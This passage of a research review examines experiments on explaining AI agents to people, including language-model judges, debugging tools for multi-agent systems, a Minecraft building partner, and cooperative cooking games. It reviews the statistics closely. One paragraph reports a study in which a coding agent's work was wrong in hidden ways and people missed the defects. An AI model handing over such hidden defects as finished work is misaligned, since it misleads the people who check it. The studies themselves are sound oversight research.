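| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

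Correctness rose for all five models, but preference rose clearly for only one. The correctness gain comes partly from how Gyevnár and colleagues chose the explanations. AXIS writes a new explanation in every round, about five on average, and the table uses the one that scored highest on correctness and preference combined. The models without the simulator had only one attempt, so AXIS would usually score higher even if the simulator added nothing.

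The prediction scores are less affected by this problem, because they did not determine which explanation counted. Averaged over the five models (a calculation that is not in the paper), accuracy on goals was 52% with explanations written without the simulator and 65% with AXIS. For next actions it was 53% and 57%, and the entire gain came from Llama. With no explanation, accuracy was 56% for goals and 53% for actions, so explanations written without the simulator did not help. The standard errors suggest that there were only 22 questions per model, so a 14-point difference is three questions.

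AXIS worked best when every vehicle drove sensibly. In scenarios with an irrational driver, the language models mostly ignored the odd behaviour and never simulated it. In scenarios with hidden vehicles, the models either missed the hidden vehicle or treated every other vehicle as hidden.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

In the AXIS evaluation, another language model, Claude 3.5, did all the predicting and rating, and no people took part. The results show that one model's text helped another model infer where a vehicle was going, but not whether it would help a passenger or a safety inspector.

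Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that their judge was biased. It often gave low preference scores to explanations that lacked exact times and distances, details that people may find superfluous. They also suspect that long explanations from the reasoning models confused it.

To justify the substitution, they cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), in which seven language models stood in for the participants of one user study. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but some matched people more closely than others.

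Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran a much broader test, with 14 models and five studies of explanations. They scored how closely the models' rankings of the explanations in each study matched people's, with 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for reversed ones. The average score was 0.65, ranging from 0.51 for advice to rejected loan applicants to 0.76 for film recommendations.

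These averages are less impressive than they sound because three of the studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three items scores 0.5 or better half the time. Strong models could also get the order wrong. In a task where people improved a classifier, Claude 4.8 Opus scored −0.5, while the much older and smaller GPT-4o mini scored 1. None of the five studies had people predict an agent.

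Kenny and colleagues also work out when a stand-in can be trusted to rank two explanations. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be the average human scores for the two, and εᵢ and εⱼ the model's errors on each. The model is certain to get the order right if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

A judge's errors cancel out in a comparison only if they affect both explanations equally. The AXIS judge's bias towards exact figures favours one kind of explanation, so it doesn't cancel out, and several of the differences the judge had to rank were small.

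In the search-and-rescue study, GPT-4o ranked explanations against a list of facts and usually put the path explanations first, while people had no significant preference between those and explanations from recorded moves. The tasks differed, since people had no such list and chose the more helpful explanation. But on this evidence, a model's ranking can't replace people's preferences. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement user tests and narrow down the candidates.

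### Teams of language-model agents

The agents in the studies described so far controlled robots, tanks or cars. Teams of language model agents now search the web, write code and message one another, and their logs are long enough to need explaining. A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none in which people predicted what such a team would do next. Existing experiments test whether people can find out what went wrong after a failure.

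In *DiLLS* (2026), 12 developers examined failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs four others. Each developer had 20 minutes for one case with the raw log and 20 minutes for another with a tool that summarises the run in three layers: plans, actions and single operations. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the summaries and 2.25 with the log (p < 0.05). Their confidence was 4.5 out of 5 with the summaries and 3.4 with the log.

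The study had no answer key, so a longer list of failures could include false ones. All three people who examined a case reported the same failure 58% of the time when they used the summaries, compared with 20% when they used the log. But the tool marks plans and steps as failed, so they may have agreed because they saw the same marks. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats several steps in a run as reasonable candidates for the cause, which would make an answer key hard to write.

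*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that lets developers rewind a five-agent team, edit a message and watch what happens next. Six people described the errors in failed runs equally well with this tool and with a reduced version, though five preferred the full one. Eight others received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the team to the right answer. Two succeeded, yet the group rated the rewinding feature 4.9 out of 5. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) collected only ratings. Its eight participants preferred a flowchart of the team's work to logs and a commercial dashboard.

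Experiments with single coding agents had clearer measures:

- *AgentStepper* (2026) gave half of its 12 participants a tool for stepping through an agent's run and the other half ordinary logs. People with the tool found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12. On 14 questions about what an agent had done, the median scores were 67% and 64%. The paper reports a significant difference for each of the two bugs, but an exact test of three people out of five against one out of six gives a p-value of about 0.24 (this check is not from the paper).
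- *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) compared raw logs, a language model's explanations and structured reports with 20 people. Average accuracy in naming the root cause was highest with the structured reports, at 89% in one group and 76% in the other. The lowest averages were 42% and 18%.

Higher confidence, as in *DiLLS*, is weak evidence that people have understood an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that states a task's requirements and the assumptions made by an agent that operates a computer. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in hidden ways. People who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident, because they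 had run only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect.

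## Minecraft: explanations that helped novices and slowed experts

In most of the experiments so far, people only had to study an explanation and answer questions about it. Someone working alongside an agent has to read while the work goes on, so an explanation can take more time than it saves. Paleja and colleagues studied both situations in Minecraft, where a person and a robot partner build a house together. In one experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about the robot. In the other, 30 different people built with the robot while the researchers timed them. The explanation that taught viewers the most did not make either novice or expert builders faster.

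### The house and the partner

The house has four levels and nearly 90 pieces. Most are planks and stone blocks, and the rest are stairs, doors, gates and fences, which someone first has to craft from wood. Only the person can place pieces. The partner collects wood and stone, crafts tools, sticks and planks, and puts its surplus in a shared chest. The person can also collect and craft, so the two can easily duplicate each other's work. The person can't message the partner but can always see the partner's screen next to the game.

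The partner has two small decision trees, each with three tests and four end points. It uses the first to guess what the person is doing, such as building, chopping or crafting, and the second to choose its own next job based on that guess. The researchers wrote five versions of the second tree, one for each phase of the build, and a separate rule switches between them as the house progresses. After each job, the partner puts its surplus in the chest and goes through the trees again.

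Each person saw the two views of the game alone, with a short status phrase, or with the full decision tree.

### What viewers learned

The 48 viewers took part online and were about 22 years old on average. Each watched three episodes of about ten minutes, one with each display, in random order. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game with a quiz on the three levels of situation awareness. Viewers had to answer from memory, unlike participants in the search-and-rescue studies.

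The table paraphrases questions from the paper's supplement. The last column gives the score a random guess would get, which is not in the paper.

| Level | Sample question | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | 25% |
| 2. Comprehension | True or false: the partner takes into account whether the person is crafting | 50% |
| 3. Prediction | If the person repeats the current action, what will the partner do next? | 25% |

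Neither explanation improved perception. Paleja and colleagues attribute this to the two views of the game, which already let people see what was going on. Both explanations improved comprehension compared with no explanation (p < 0.05 for the phrase and p < 0.001 for the tree), and the tree improved it more than the phrase did (p < 0.05). Only the tree improved prediction (p < 0.05).

The gain in comprehension was much more consistent than the gain in prediction. Viewers' comprehension scores put the three displays in moderately similar orders, with agreement of 0.36 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For prediction, the choice of display accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores that remains after removing differences between people, and the overall p-value is about 0.02. These figures are calculated from the published statistics and do not appear in the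 paper.

The content of the questions also limits what the prediction result means. The supplement lists six questions at this level. Four are about which conditions must hold for the partner to do a certain job, such as mining cobblestone. Another is about what the person should do to get the partner to chop wood when the chest already holds ten pieces, and only one is about what the partner will do next.

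Most of these questions ask for a rule that the tree displays, so someone who remembered the tree could answer them, while someone who saw only phrases had to infer the rule from the partner's behaviour. If each quiz had three questions per level, every viewer answered 45 prediction questions drawn from the same six questions, which gave them many chances to learn what to look for in the tree. The result shows that people could remember and apply rules they had just read, which is useful for steering a partner. Because the published results combine all six questions, they don't show whether people became better at anticipating the partner's next move.

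### What builders gained and lost

The participants were 18 to 23 years old, and all had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The researchers would dismiss anyone who took more than ten minutes to finish a tutorial. Each participant first built the whole house alone while the partner stood idle, then built it three more times with the partner's help, once with each display, in random order.

The researchers told participants that they would play with three different partners, although all three ran the same program. Before each build, participants watched a 30-second video about the display. They also read a short tutorial for the phrase or the tree. The tree's tutorial included questions to check that they could read the tree.

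Half of the 30 builders saw explanations only of the partner's choice of job. The other half also saw explanations of the partner's guess about what the builder was doing. The phrase display showed this guess in words, such as "Human is Building", and the tree display showed two trees at once.

People who had built quickly alone also built quickly with the partner (p < 0.001). The solo times fell into two clusters, and Paleja and colleagues analysed the 17 faster builders ("experts") and the 13 slower ones ("novices") separately.

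Novices finished the house faster with the phrase than with either the tree or no explanation (p < 0.05 for both). They were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation. Showing novices the partner's guess about them as well made no significant difference.

Experts were slower with explanations than without (t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05). This comparison seems to combine the phrase and the tree, so it doesn't show which of them caused the slowdown. Experts who saw both the partner's choice of job and its guess about them were slower than experts who saw only the choice of job (p < 0.05).

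The study labeled players "novices" or "experts" by how quickly they built a virtual house, not by how much they knew about the partner or about AI. It excluded people who were new to the game, so it can't show how explanations affect beginners.

### Better prediction without faster building

The best choice of explanation depended on the experiment and on the participants' expertise. In the watching experiment, the tree had the best comprehension results and was the only display that improved prediction. When participants were timed, the phrase was the best choice for novices, while experts did best with no explanation.

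Low fidelity can't explain why the builders slowed down, because the tree on the screen is the rule the partner uses to choose its jobs. The trees omit only the separate rule that switches between the five versions. In the StarCraft studies, by contrast, a script or a diagram approximated a trained agent. If an inaccurate approximation had slowed the builders, a better one might have solved the problem.

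The tree may have failed to speed up the work because it contains information that a builder rarely needs. Suppose the partner is chopping birch wood. The player can see this at a glance from the phrase and collect stone instead. The tree also shows what the partner would do if the player started mining, but to find this out, the player has to read the tests, check the current state of the chest and the house, and work out which action leads to which job. By then, the partner may have finished chopping and started another job.

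The researchers had also used a 30-person pilot study to adjust the partner's rules so that it would cooperate well. Players gain little from steering a partner that already brings useful materials. The tree might help more with a partner that often does the wrong thing, because the player could find out why and change the partner's behavior.

The evidence for this mismatch has a weakness, because the viewers and the builders were different people. Paleja and colleagues kept the experiments separate because interrupting people with quizzes can distract them, cause stress and lead to failures, so nobody tested how well the builders understood the partner. The paper describes the tree display in the building experiment as supporting all three levels of awareness, but it bases this on the scores of viewers who had nothing else to do.

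Builders may have learned less from the tree than viewers did, because they were also building a house. If so, the experiments show that an explanation that improves viewers' predictions doesn't necessarily help people who are busy, but not that people who could predict the partner failed to benefit from that ability. A few quiz questions after the last build would have helped to test whether builders had learned less, without interrupting the work.

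### Is it cognitive overload?

Paleja and colleagues interpret the results to mean that explanations can overload people. Novices benefited from a short phrase but not from the tree, which takes more thought. Experts probably already had an accurate picture of such a cooperative partner, so reading about it took their attention and gave them little they needed. The researchers support this by noting that experts were even slower when they saw more of the partner's reasoning.

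The paper's abstract reports that novices "are susceptible to cognitive overhead (p < 0.05)". The p-value comes from a comparison of building times, which don't measure cognitive load directly. Participants did rate their workload directly, on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, after each build. According to the supplement, their ratings did not differ significantly between the three displays or between the two amounts of information. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (Paleja, 2023), a doctoral dissertation with a chapter on the same experiments, repeats the overload interpretation without new data on workload.

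The questionnaire doesn't rule out overload. Its reliability, or how consistently the answers to its items go together, was 0.68 in this study, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. At that reliability, noise in the answers would make a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations look like about 0.41, which a study with 30 people could easily miss (this estimate is not from the paper).

If the phrase made the work easier for novices and harder for experts, the two effects could also have cancelled out in the combined average. The researchers write that experts and novices answered the questionnaires similarly, and they report only the combined results.

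A simpler possible explanation than overload is that experts spent time looking at the trees. A player who stops for ten seconds to look at a tree finishes later unless the information saves at least ten seconds elsewhere. The player need not feel any strain, because people can slow down to keep a task manageable. This explanation fits the results at least as well as overload does, since experts took longer but participants did not report a higher workload.

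Experts may also have had less time to save. They collected and crafted quickly on their own, so a mistake in dividing the work probably lost them less time than it lost a novice. The same few seconds of reading could then help a novice and delay an expert. This account is close to Paleja and colleagues' proposal that, for experts, the attention that explanations require outweighs their benefit, but it doesn't address how much information people can process.

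Curiosity is another possible cause. The researchers note that players could do anything from ignoring the partner to provoking it in order to understand it better. A tree could encourage such experiments, because it shows which action by the player would change the partner's behaviour. Experimenting would take time during a single build and might help in later ones. But participants used each display for only one build and believed the next partner would be a different one, so they had little reason to spend time learning.

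These possible causes would lead to different designs. If the tree overloads people, it should be simpler or appear at quieter moments. If people only lose time reading it, they could study it before the task starts. The researchers could have begun to tell these causes apart by recording where players looked or how long they stood still while an explanation was on screen. Building time shows only the net effect of the explanations' benefits and drawbacks.

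Studies with other tasks suggest that explanations don't always increase workload. In the tank game, people found reward bars more demanding than saliency maps, but *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) reports that explanations designed to be easy to interpret improved people's performance and reduced their mental workload. The effect seems to depend on what people have to read and when.

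### How reliable is the difference between novices and experts?

Paleja and colleagues decided to compare experts with novices only after noticing the two clusters in the data. They had also collected information such as age, personality and years of gaming, so they could have divided the 30 participants in many other ways. The more ways there are to split the data, the more likely one of them is to produce a striking pattern by chance.

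The split is still better than many others of this kind. It uses times from the solo build, which came before anyone had seen an explanation, so the explanations can't have influenced who counted as an expert. Building speed is also an obvious way to divide players when the outcome is building time. But the split treats everyone within a group alike. Analyzing the solo times themselves could have shown whether the benefit of the phrase declines steadily as players get faster.

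The researchers tested novices and experts separately. For novices they compared all three displays, and for experts they compared builds with explanations to builds without. They don't report a test of whether the effect of explanations differed between the groups, or whether explanations changed building times for all 30 people combined.

The experts' slowdown is the least certain of the main results. A test with one observation for each of the 17 experts would have 16 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 33, which is what a test on 34 separate observations would have. Each expert built the house twice with an explanation, so the researchers probably counted each expert twice, comparing the time of each of these 34 builds with the same person's time without an explanation.

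Each person's two differences are measured against the same build without an explanation. If an expert was unusually fast in that build, both of the other builds will look slow. A test that treats the 34 differences as independent therefore overstates the evidence.

With a rough correction, which is not from the paper, the slowdown would no longer be significant. Suppose a person's building times vary by the same amount with each display, and a lucky build with one display doesn't change the chance of a lucky build with the next. The two differences then have a correlation of 0.5, and the correct standard error is √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times as large as the one in the test. The t-value falls from 2.09 to about 1.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.11 with 16 degrees of freedom.

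The novices' result doesn't have this problem. Its degrees of freedom fit the design, and the overall p-value for the three displays is about 0.02. But 13 people can't be split evenly among the six possible orders of the displays. Everyone built the same house four times, and the slower players probably had the most to learn from repetition. If they saw the phrase last more often than the other displays, practice could explain part of its advantage.

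The finding that experts were slower with more information has a similar weakness. It compares different people, and the two groups had only 17 experts in total. The researchers assigned people at random, but with so few, one group can easily end up with slower players. The p-value is about 0.04, so a modest imbalance could produce the result.

With 13 or 17 people, a comparison of two displays can reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations or more (this estimate is not from the paper). Finding no significant benefit from the tree is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't help novices. Novices were significantly faster with the phrase than with the tree, which is stronger evidence against the tree.

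The evidence that a short phrase helped slower players is reasonable but needs confirmation. The evidence that explanations slow down faster players is weaker, though the idea is plausible. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) later found that explanations had no significant effect on performance among 38 mostly experienced players of another game.

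### A partner designed to be readable

The partner's small, hand-written policy allowed a clean test of the explanations, but it also makes the results hard to apply to trained agents. Fernandes and Sardinha note that writing the policy by hand gives researchers complete control over what an explanation contains and when it appears. They also object that the partner was more an assistant than an equal, since it could fetch materials but not build. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are limited to teams whose members have different abilities.

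They defend the hand-written trees as stand-ins for trees that a program could learn. Paleja's dissertation offers some support, describing a method that trains a policy as a tree, so that the tree is again the policy itself and not a copy. In several simulated driving tasks, these policies did about as well as neural networks or better, with far fewer parameters.

The learned trees were harder to read, however. Those for the driving tasks had 16 end points, compared with four in Minecraft, and in most versions each end point held a small formula instead of a named action. Paleja and colleagues did not vary the size of the tree, so their results don't show how quickly reading difficulty increases with size. If a tree with three tests didn't help people who were busy building, a larger one would have to offer considerably more useful information to help them.

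The display would also grow with the number of partners. Three partners like this one would need three job trees that change from phase to phase, and three more to show what each partner thinks the player is doing. With status phrases, the player would follow only three short lines of text, or six if they included each partner's guess about what the player is doing. The phrases wouldn't explain how the partners coordinate, but a busy player could keep up with them.

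### Higher ratings for the same partner

After each build, participants filled in questionnaires about the partner, which Paleja and colleagues scored on ten scales, including workload. Across all 30 people, scores on four of the scales differed significantly between the displays. Compared with having no explanation, people who saw the tree considered the partner more intelligent and a better teammate, felt closer to it, and rated the working relationship more highly. They also felt closer to the partner with the phrase than with no explanation.

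The partner was the same program every time, so the higher ratings for intelligence reflect what the tree led people to believe. They may have been partly justified, because the tree shows that the partner takes the player's actions into account, and a player who saw only its behaviour might have missed that. Despite the higher ratings, the tree made neither group build faster.

Some of the differences are also less certain than others. For the teammate rating, the paper reports an overall p < 0.05, but recalculating the p-value from the published statistic gives almost exactly 0.05. For intelligence, the paper reports p < 0.01 for the tree versus no explanation, while the supplement reports p < 0.05. A strict correction for testing ten scales would lower the threshold to 0.005, and only closeness, at about 0.002, would pass it.

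Paleja and colleagues write in their discussion that all users found the partner with the tree more trustworthy and more capable of learning. Their results support this only for the 15 people who saw the partner's choice of job but not its guess about them. The published tests show no such gain in trust among the 15 who saw both trees, the most complete explanation.

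## Does better understanding make human-agent teams perform better? Four later experiments

Paleja and colleagues did not test whether the people who understood their Minecraft partner best also worked best with it. In later experiments with other games and simulated missions, people received explanations before the work, during it or between rounds. None showed a lasting gain in team performance from explanations alone, but people did better in some first rounds and when they could change how their partner behaved.

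### Agents that gave reasons for refusing

Understanding a teammate should help most when a decision depends on it, such as whom to ask for help. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022) studied this decision in two simulated missions, each with one person and two agents. The team searched a ship for fires, leaks and broken equipment in one mission and rescued victims from damaged buildings in the other. The teammates had different skills and could ask each other to take over tasks.

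In the ship mission, an agent with nothing left to do accepted every request. An agent that still had tasks refused if the teammate who asked was better at the task, if the task was too far away, or if its own list of tasks was much longer. Without knowing the reason for a refusal, a person could mistake a busy agent for an unskilled one and stop asking it for help. Each participant therefore did one mission with agents that explained their requests and answers, and the other with agents that didn't.

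In a trial without people, teams of five agents searched the ship 100 times in an easy scenario and 100 times in a hard one. Teams whose agents knew one another's skills and swapped tasks accordingly took 46% less time in the easy scenario and 43% less in the hard one than teams that never swapped.

The main experiment had 44 participants, but technical problems eliminated eight of them. After each mission, the participants looked at pictures of new situations and predicted whether a particular agent would ask for help, accept a request or refuse one. Their average score was 0.74 after working with agents that explained themselves and 0.59 after working with agents that didn't (p = 0.030).

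This result is harder to interpret because most of the available points were for giving reasons, which the explaining agents had supplied. Each answer could earn one point for the right prediction and up to three for correct reasons. In open questions, people also named more valid reasons for swapping tasks after working with the explaining agents (7.7 on average, compared with 4.7), and they mentioned workload about twice as often.

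Explanations made no significant difference on two other tests, in which people chose the best agent for a task (p = 0.22) and the best task for an agent (p = 0.82). Both tests required knowledge of the agents' skills, which had made the agent-only teams so fast. People could watch both agents throughout the mission, so they may have learned the skills without being told. The researchers compared the two kinds of agent on seven measures, so a single p-value of 0.03 is modest evidence that mental models became more accurate.

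According to the paper's abstract, the better mental models did not lead to better team performance. But the paper includes no finishing times or scores for the teams that included people. The conclusion is based on questionnaires, in which people found the collaboration about equally fluent with both kinds of agent. They also rated the mental effort slightly lower with explanations, at 11.0 compared with 11.6 on a 20-point scale. This difference is described in the text as not significant, but the p-value in the results table is 0.012. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people who understood the agents better also finished faster.

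### A joint plan before the start

Many tasks have several workable plans, and a team can coordinate poorly when its members start on different ones. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tried to prevent this by showing people a joint plan before the game. In their maze game, a person and a simulated robot must each collect a jewel and then reach an exit. Doors block the jewels and open only while someone stands on a button, so the partners have to agree on who opens which door for whom.

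A program prepares the explanations in three steps.

1. It groups recorded games by strategy, so that games in which the partners divided the work in a similar way end up together.
2. For each strategy, it looks for "landmarks", which are situations that every game with that strategy passes through. In the maze, one landmark might have the person on the upper button while the robot holds the upper jewel.
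3. ChatGPT describes in a short sentence what happens between one landmark and the next.

Participants saw images of the landmarks with text, a video that paused at each landmark to show the text, a plain video of the strategy, or nothing. They also played a second game, in which a person and two robots had to cross the same space without colliding. The analysis covers 43 of the 49 people who took part.

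In the maze, people who saw landmarks in either form finished the first game faster than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.01 for both), but plain videos did not help significantly. In the crossing game, all three kinds of explanation made the first game faster (p = 0.03 or 0.04 for each).

These results depend on control groups of only eight people in the maze and seven in the crossing game. The researchers also removed outliers before each analysis. The published degrees of freedom imply that they kept 41 of the 43 times for the first maze game, but only 34 of 43 for the first crossing game. Removing a fifth of the times could change a result considerably, and the paper doesn't report the results with the outliers included.

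The robot then led the participants through the remaining strategies, giving everyone except the control group an explanation before each game. In the last game, participants played with a new partner that chose a strategy at random and gave no explanation. The groups no longer differed significantly in speed in either the maze (p = 0.79) or the crossing game (p = 0.29).

By then, people who had seen landmarks had tried more strategies, while those without explanations had mostly repeated the first one. This wider experience gave them no measurable advantage with a new partner. Pandya and colleagues suggest that practising the same maze four times had prepared everyone well enough.

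A landmark tells the person what to do as well as what the robot will do, so it may have worked mainly as an instruction. The study included no prediction questions, so it is unclear whether people understood the robot any better. The timing may also have helped, because people studied the plan before they started to play, whereas the Minecraft builders had to read while the researchers timed them.

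### Reading a partner's policy and rewriting it

Understanding a partner has limited value if the partner plays badly and the person can't do anything about it. Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, give an example from Overcooked-AI, a research version of a cooking game in which two players make and serve soup together. They tested a publicly available trained agent in a ring-shaped kitchen. When the human player passed ingredients across the counter, the quicker method, the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining game and the team scored 0. When the human carried everything around the kitchen, as the agent did, the team scored 40.

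To let people correct such a partner, the researchers trained agents whose policy was a decision tree with 256 end points, then removed every branch that could never apply. This left trees with two end points in one kitchen and three in the other, even smaller than those in Minecraft. Each end point gives probabilities for several actions, so even someone who knows the tree by heart can't always be sure of the next action.

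Fifty people, ten per condition, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the "forced" kitchen, a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass items to each other. In the "optional" kitchen, players could work separately, but soups that mixed ingredients from both sides earned more. People saw or changed the tree only between rounds. The table shows the results for the optional kitchen.

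| Partner | Between rounds | Best score compared with the fixed, hidden tree | Improved from round 1 to round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | The person views the tree and can change it | Higher | Yes |
| Self-updating tree | The agent retrains for five minutes, then the person views the new tree | No significant difference | Yes |
| Fixed, visible tree | The person views the tree | No significant difference | No |
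| Fixed, hidden tree | A pause | | No |
| Hidden neural network | A pause | Higher | No |

The fixed trees provide the cleanest test of an explanation, because the partner's policy was identical in both conditions and the only difference was whether people could see it. Seeing it brought no significant gain. Reading speed can't be the reason, because the tree was tiny and people looked at it between rounds. But with ten people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations (this estimate is not from the paper), so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

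People who could edit the tree reached higher best scores than people with any of the other tree partners (p < 0.05 for each). In the last round, when the researchers had asked everyone to score as high as possible, the editors did significantly better than only one group, the people who could see a fixed tree.

Editing also requires people to understand the tree well enough to improve it, and they then play with a better partner, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from understanding. The gain does suggest that an explanation is more useful when people can act on it.

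In the optional kitchen, people who knew decision trees improved more over the four rounds (p < 0.01). Ratings of the editing interface averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Paleja and colleagues count a score above 75 as good and one below 35 as poor, so the ratings ranged from poor to good. Most participants were engineering students, and a wider population might find it harder to edit a tree.

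The neural network, the partner that nobody could read, did best overall. It had trained with a varied population of simulated partners. In the forced kitchen, people scored higher with it than with any tree partner, and no group improved significantly over the rounds. In the optional kitchen, people scored higher with it than with every tree partner except the editable one, where the difference was not significant.

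This comparison doesn't show that readability hurts a team, because the neural network had already outscored the trees with simulated partners, 403 to 315 in the forced kitchen and 295 to 171 in the optional one. The researchers found readable policies harder to train. A team would probably do better with a strong partner it can't read than with a weak one it can, unless people have the time and skill to improve the weak one. In the optional kitchen, neither kind of partner came close to the 408 points that two simple scripted agents earned by sharing ingredients.

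### Spoken and written messages in the kitchen

Fernandes and Sardinha used the same game to test explanations during play. Their agent learned both layers of its policy. A "manager" picks one of twelve subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and a "worker" chooses the moves that carry it out. A message only has to name the current subtask, so the agent needs no separate program to approximate its policy.

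Thirty-eight people each played four 80-second games with the agent. One group read messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen, a second heard the same words from a computer voice, and a control group received no messages. The first results appeared in 2026 as a short paper at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The table gives the averages from the longer version.

| Messages | People | Score | Improvement per game |
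|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 125 | 4.6 points |
| Written | 14 | 113 | 8.0 points |
| Spoken | 10 | 116 | 11.2 points |

The two groups with messages together averaged 114 points, 11 fewer than the control group (p = 0.136, d = 0.51). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 25 points fewer to 4 points more (calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). The messages may have lowered scores a lot or not at all, but they probably did not raise them much.

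People with messages improved faster, and those with spoken messages improved fastest, but the difference between people with and without messages was not significant (p = 0.158 in the short paper and p = 0.087 in the longer version). The two versions also give different improvement rates for the control group, 5.4 and 4.6 points per game. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent even if they don't raise the best score people eventually reach.

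However, people with messages may have improved faster because they started from further behind. If the published score is each person's average over the four games and scores rose in a straight line, the control group would have gone from about 118 points in the first game to 132 in the last, and the groups with messages from about 100 to 128 (these figures are not from the paper). The messages may have distracted people at first, or the groups that received them may have had weaker players by chance. A game without messages at the start could have separated these possibilities, but the participants only watched a video and read instructions before they played.

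NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. People rated mental demand at 3.1 with written messages and 3.2 with spoken ones, on a seven-point scale. As in the Minecraft experiment, the ratings give no direct evidence of overload. Fernandes and Sardinha propose instead that messages interrupted a rhythm experienced players had already found.

They call the study underpowered, meaning it had too few participants to detect an effect of the size they observed. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between messages and no messages only if that difference was at least 0.86 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation takes about 60 people in each of two groups (this estimate is not from the paper).

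Some people in the written group also did not read the messages. One noticed them only in the last game, which was that player's best, and said they had been looking at the middle of the screen. The results for the written group therefore include both people who read the messages and people who missed them.

### When an agent should speak

The timing of the messages took some work. The manager makes a new choice ten times per second and often changes its mind. In a pilot test with eight graduate students, messages at every step were overwhelming and hard to understand. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore limited messages to four situations:

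- The person is standing in the agent's way, or next to its path.
- The agent is about to do something essential, such as adding the last onion to a soup.
- The agent has walked a certain distance since its last message.
- The agent has switched to a new subtask.

Messages also had to be at least six seconds apart, which allows at most 14 in an 80-second game. Each written message stayed on the screen for four seconds.

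The limit makes the messages readable, but the agent can change course several times between messages. One participant complained that the agent kept announcing one thing and then doing another. The messages came straight from the agent's policy, so they were accurate when sent. But the policy only reacts to the current situation and doesn't plan ahead, so a message can be out of date a second later. A player who relies on it to divide the work may go to the wrong place.

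This may be a bigger problem with a voice. In the longer version, people who heard the messages felt less of a bond with the agent, rating it 3.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.3 for written messages and 4.7 for no messages. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.003), even under a strict threshold that allows for testing 13 scales. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that people expect a partner who speaks to keep its word, while written messages are easier to overlook. One participant who heard the messages had hoped to become more synchronised with the agent but felt that it got in the way more with each game.

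This result calls for caution because the short paper reported no significant effects on any of the same questionnaires, so the finding emerged only in the later analysis. The spoken group also had only ten people. The proposed cause is plausible, but testing it would require a second agent that does what it announces. If that agent's voice did not weaken the bond, the likely cause would be broken announcements rather than speech itself.

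The four triggers depend on what the agent and the team are doing, not on what the person already knows. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) takes the person's knowledge into account. In the study, a robot and a person make apple juice in a virtual kitchen. The robot works out the fastest plan for both of them and uses the person's actions to estimate which plan they are following. If the probability that the two plans match falls below a threshold, the robot explains what it is doing, what the person should be doing, and how that action will change the kitchen. If the person carries on regardless, the robot makes a new plan around them.

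In their experiment, one group played with this robot, another with a robot that gave an explanation whenever the person had done nothing for 9.3 seconds, and a control group received no explanations. The analysis covers 27 people, who each made two orders of juice. Gao and colleagues report that people finished the first order faster with the robot that estimated their plan than without explanations (p = 0.044). The groups did not differ significantly on the second order (p = 0.658). Like the maze players, people without explanations had caught up after some practice.

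The result for the first order is weaker than the published p-value of 0.044 would imply, because the overall comparison of the three groups was not significant (F = 2.04, p = 0.152). With that F-value, the t-value for any two groups in the follow-up test that the paper names can be at most √(2 × 2.04) ≈ 2.02. The p-value would then be at least 0.13 with the test's correction and about 0.055 without it (these figures are not from the paper), so the published 0.044 probably comes from a different test. However, the researchers left out two people in the control group who got lost and never finished, which made that group look faster than it was. The real benefit may therefore be larger than the reported one.

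The experiment gives little evidence that estimating the person's plan works better than using a simple timer. The difference in speed between the two robots was not significant (p = 0.12), although people found the one that estimated their plan more helpful. Similarly, *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration, but not how the team performed.

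An agent that speaks only when the person seems to have misunderstood could still be valuable for experts, because it would not take up the time of someone who already follows the best plan. But Gao and colleagues treat the robot's plan as the correct one, so an expert with a better plan would trigger an explanation for departing from the robot's. Their experiment could not test this, because none of the participants had played the commercial game that inspired the kitchen.

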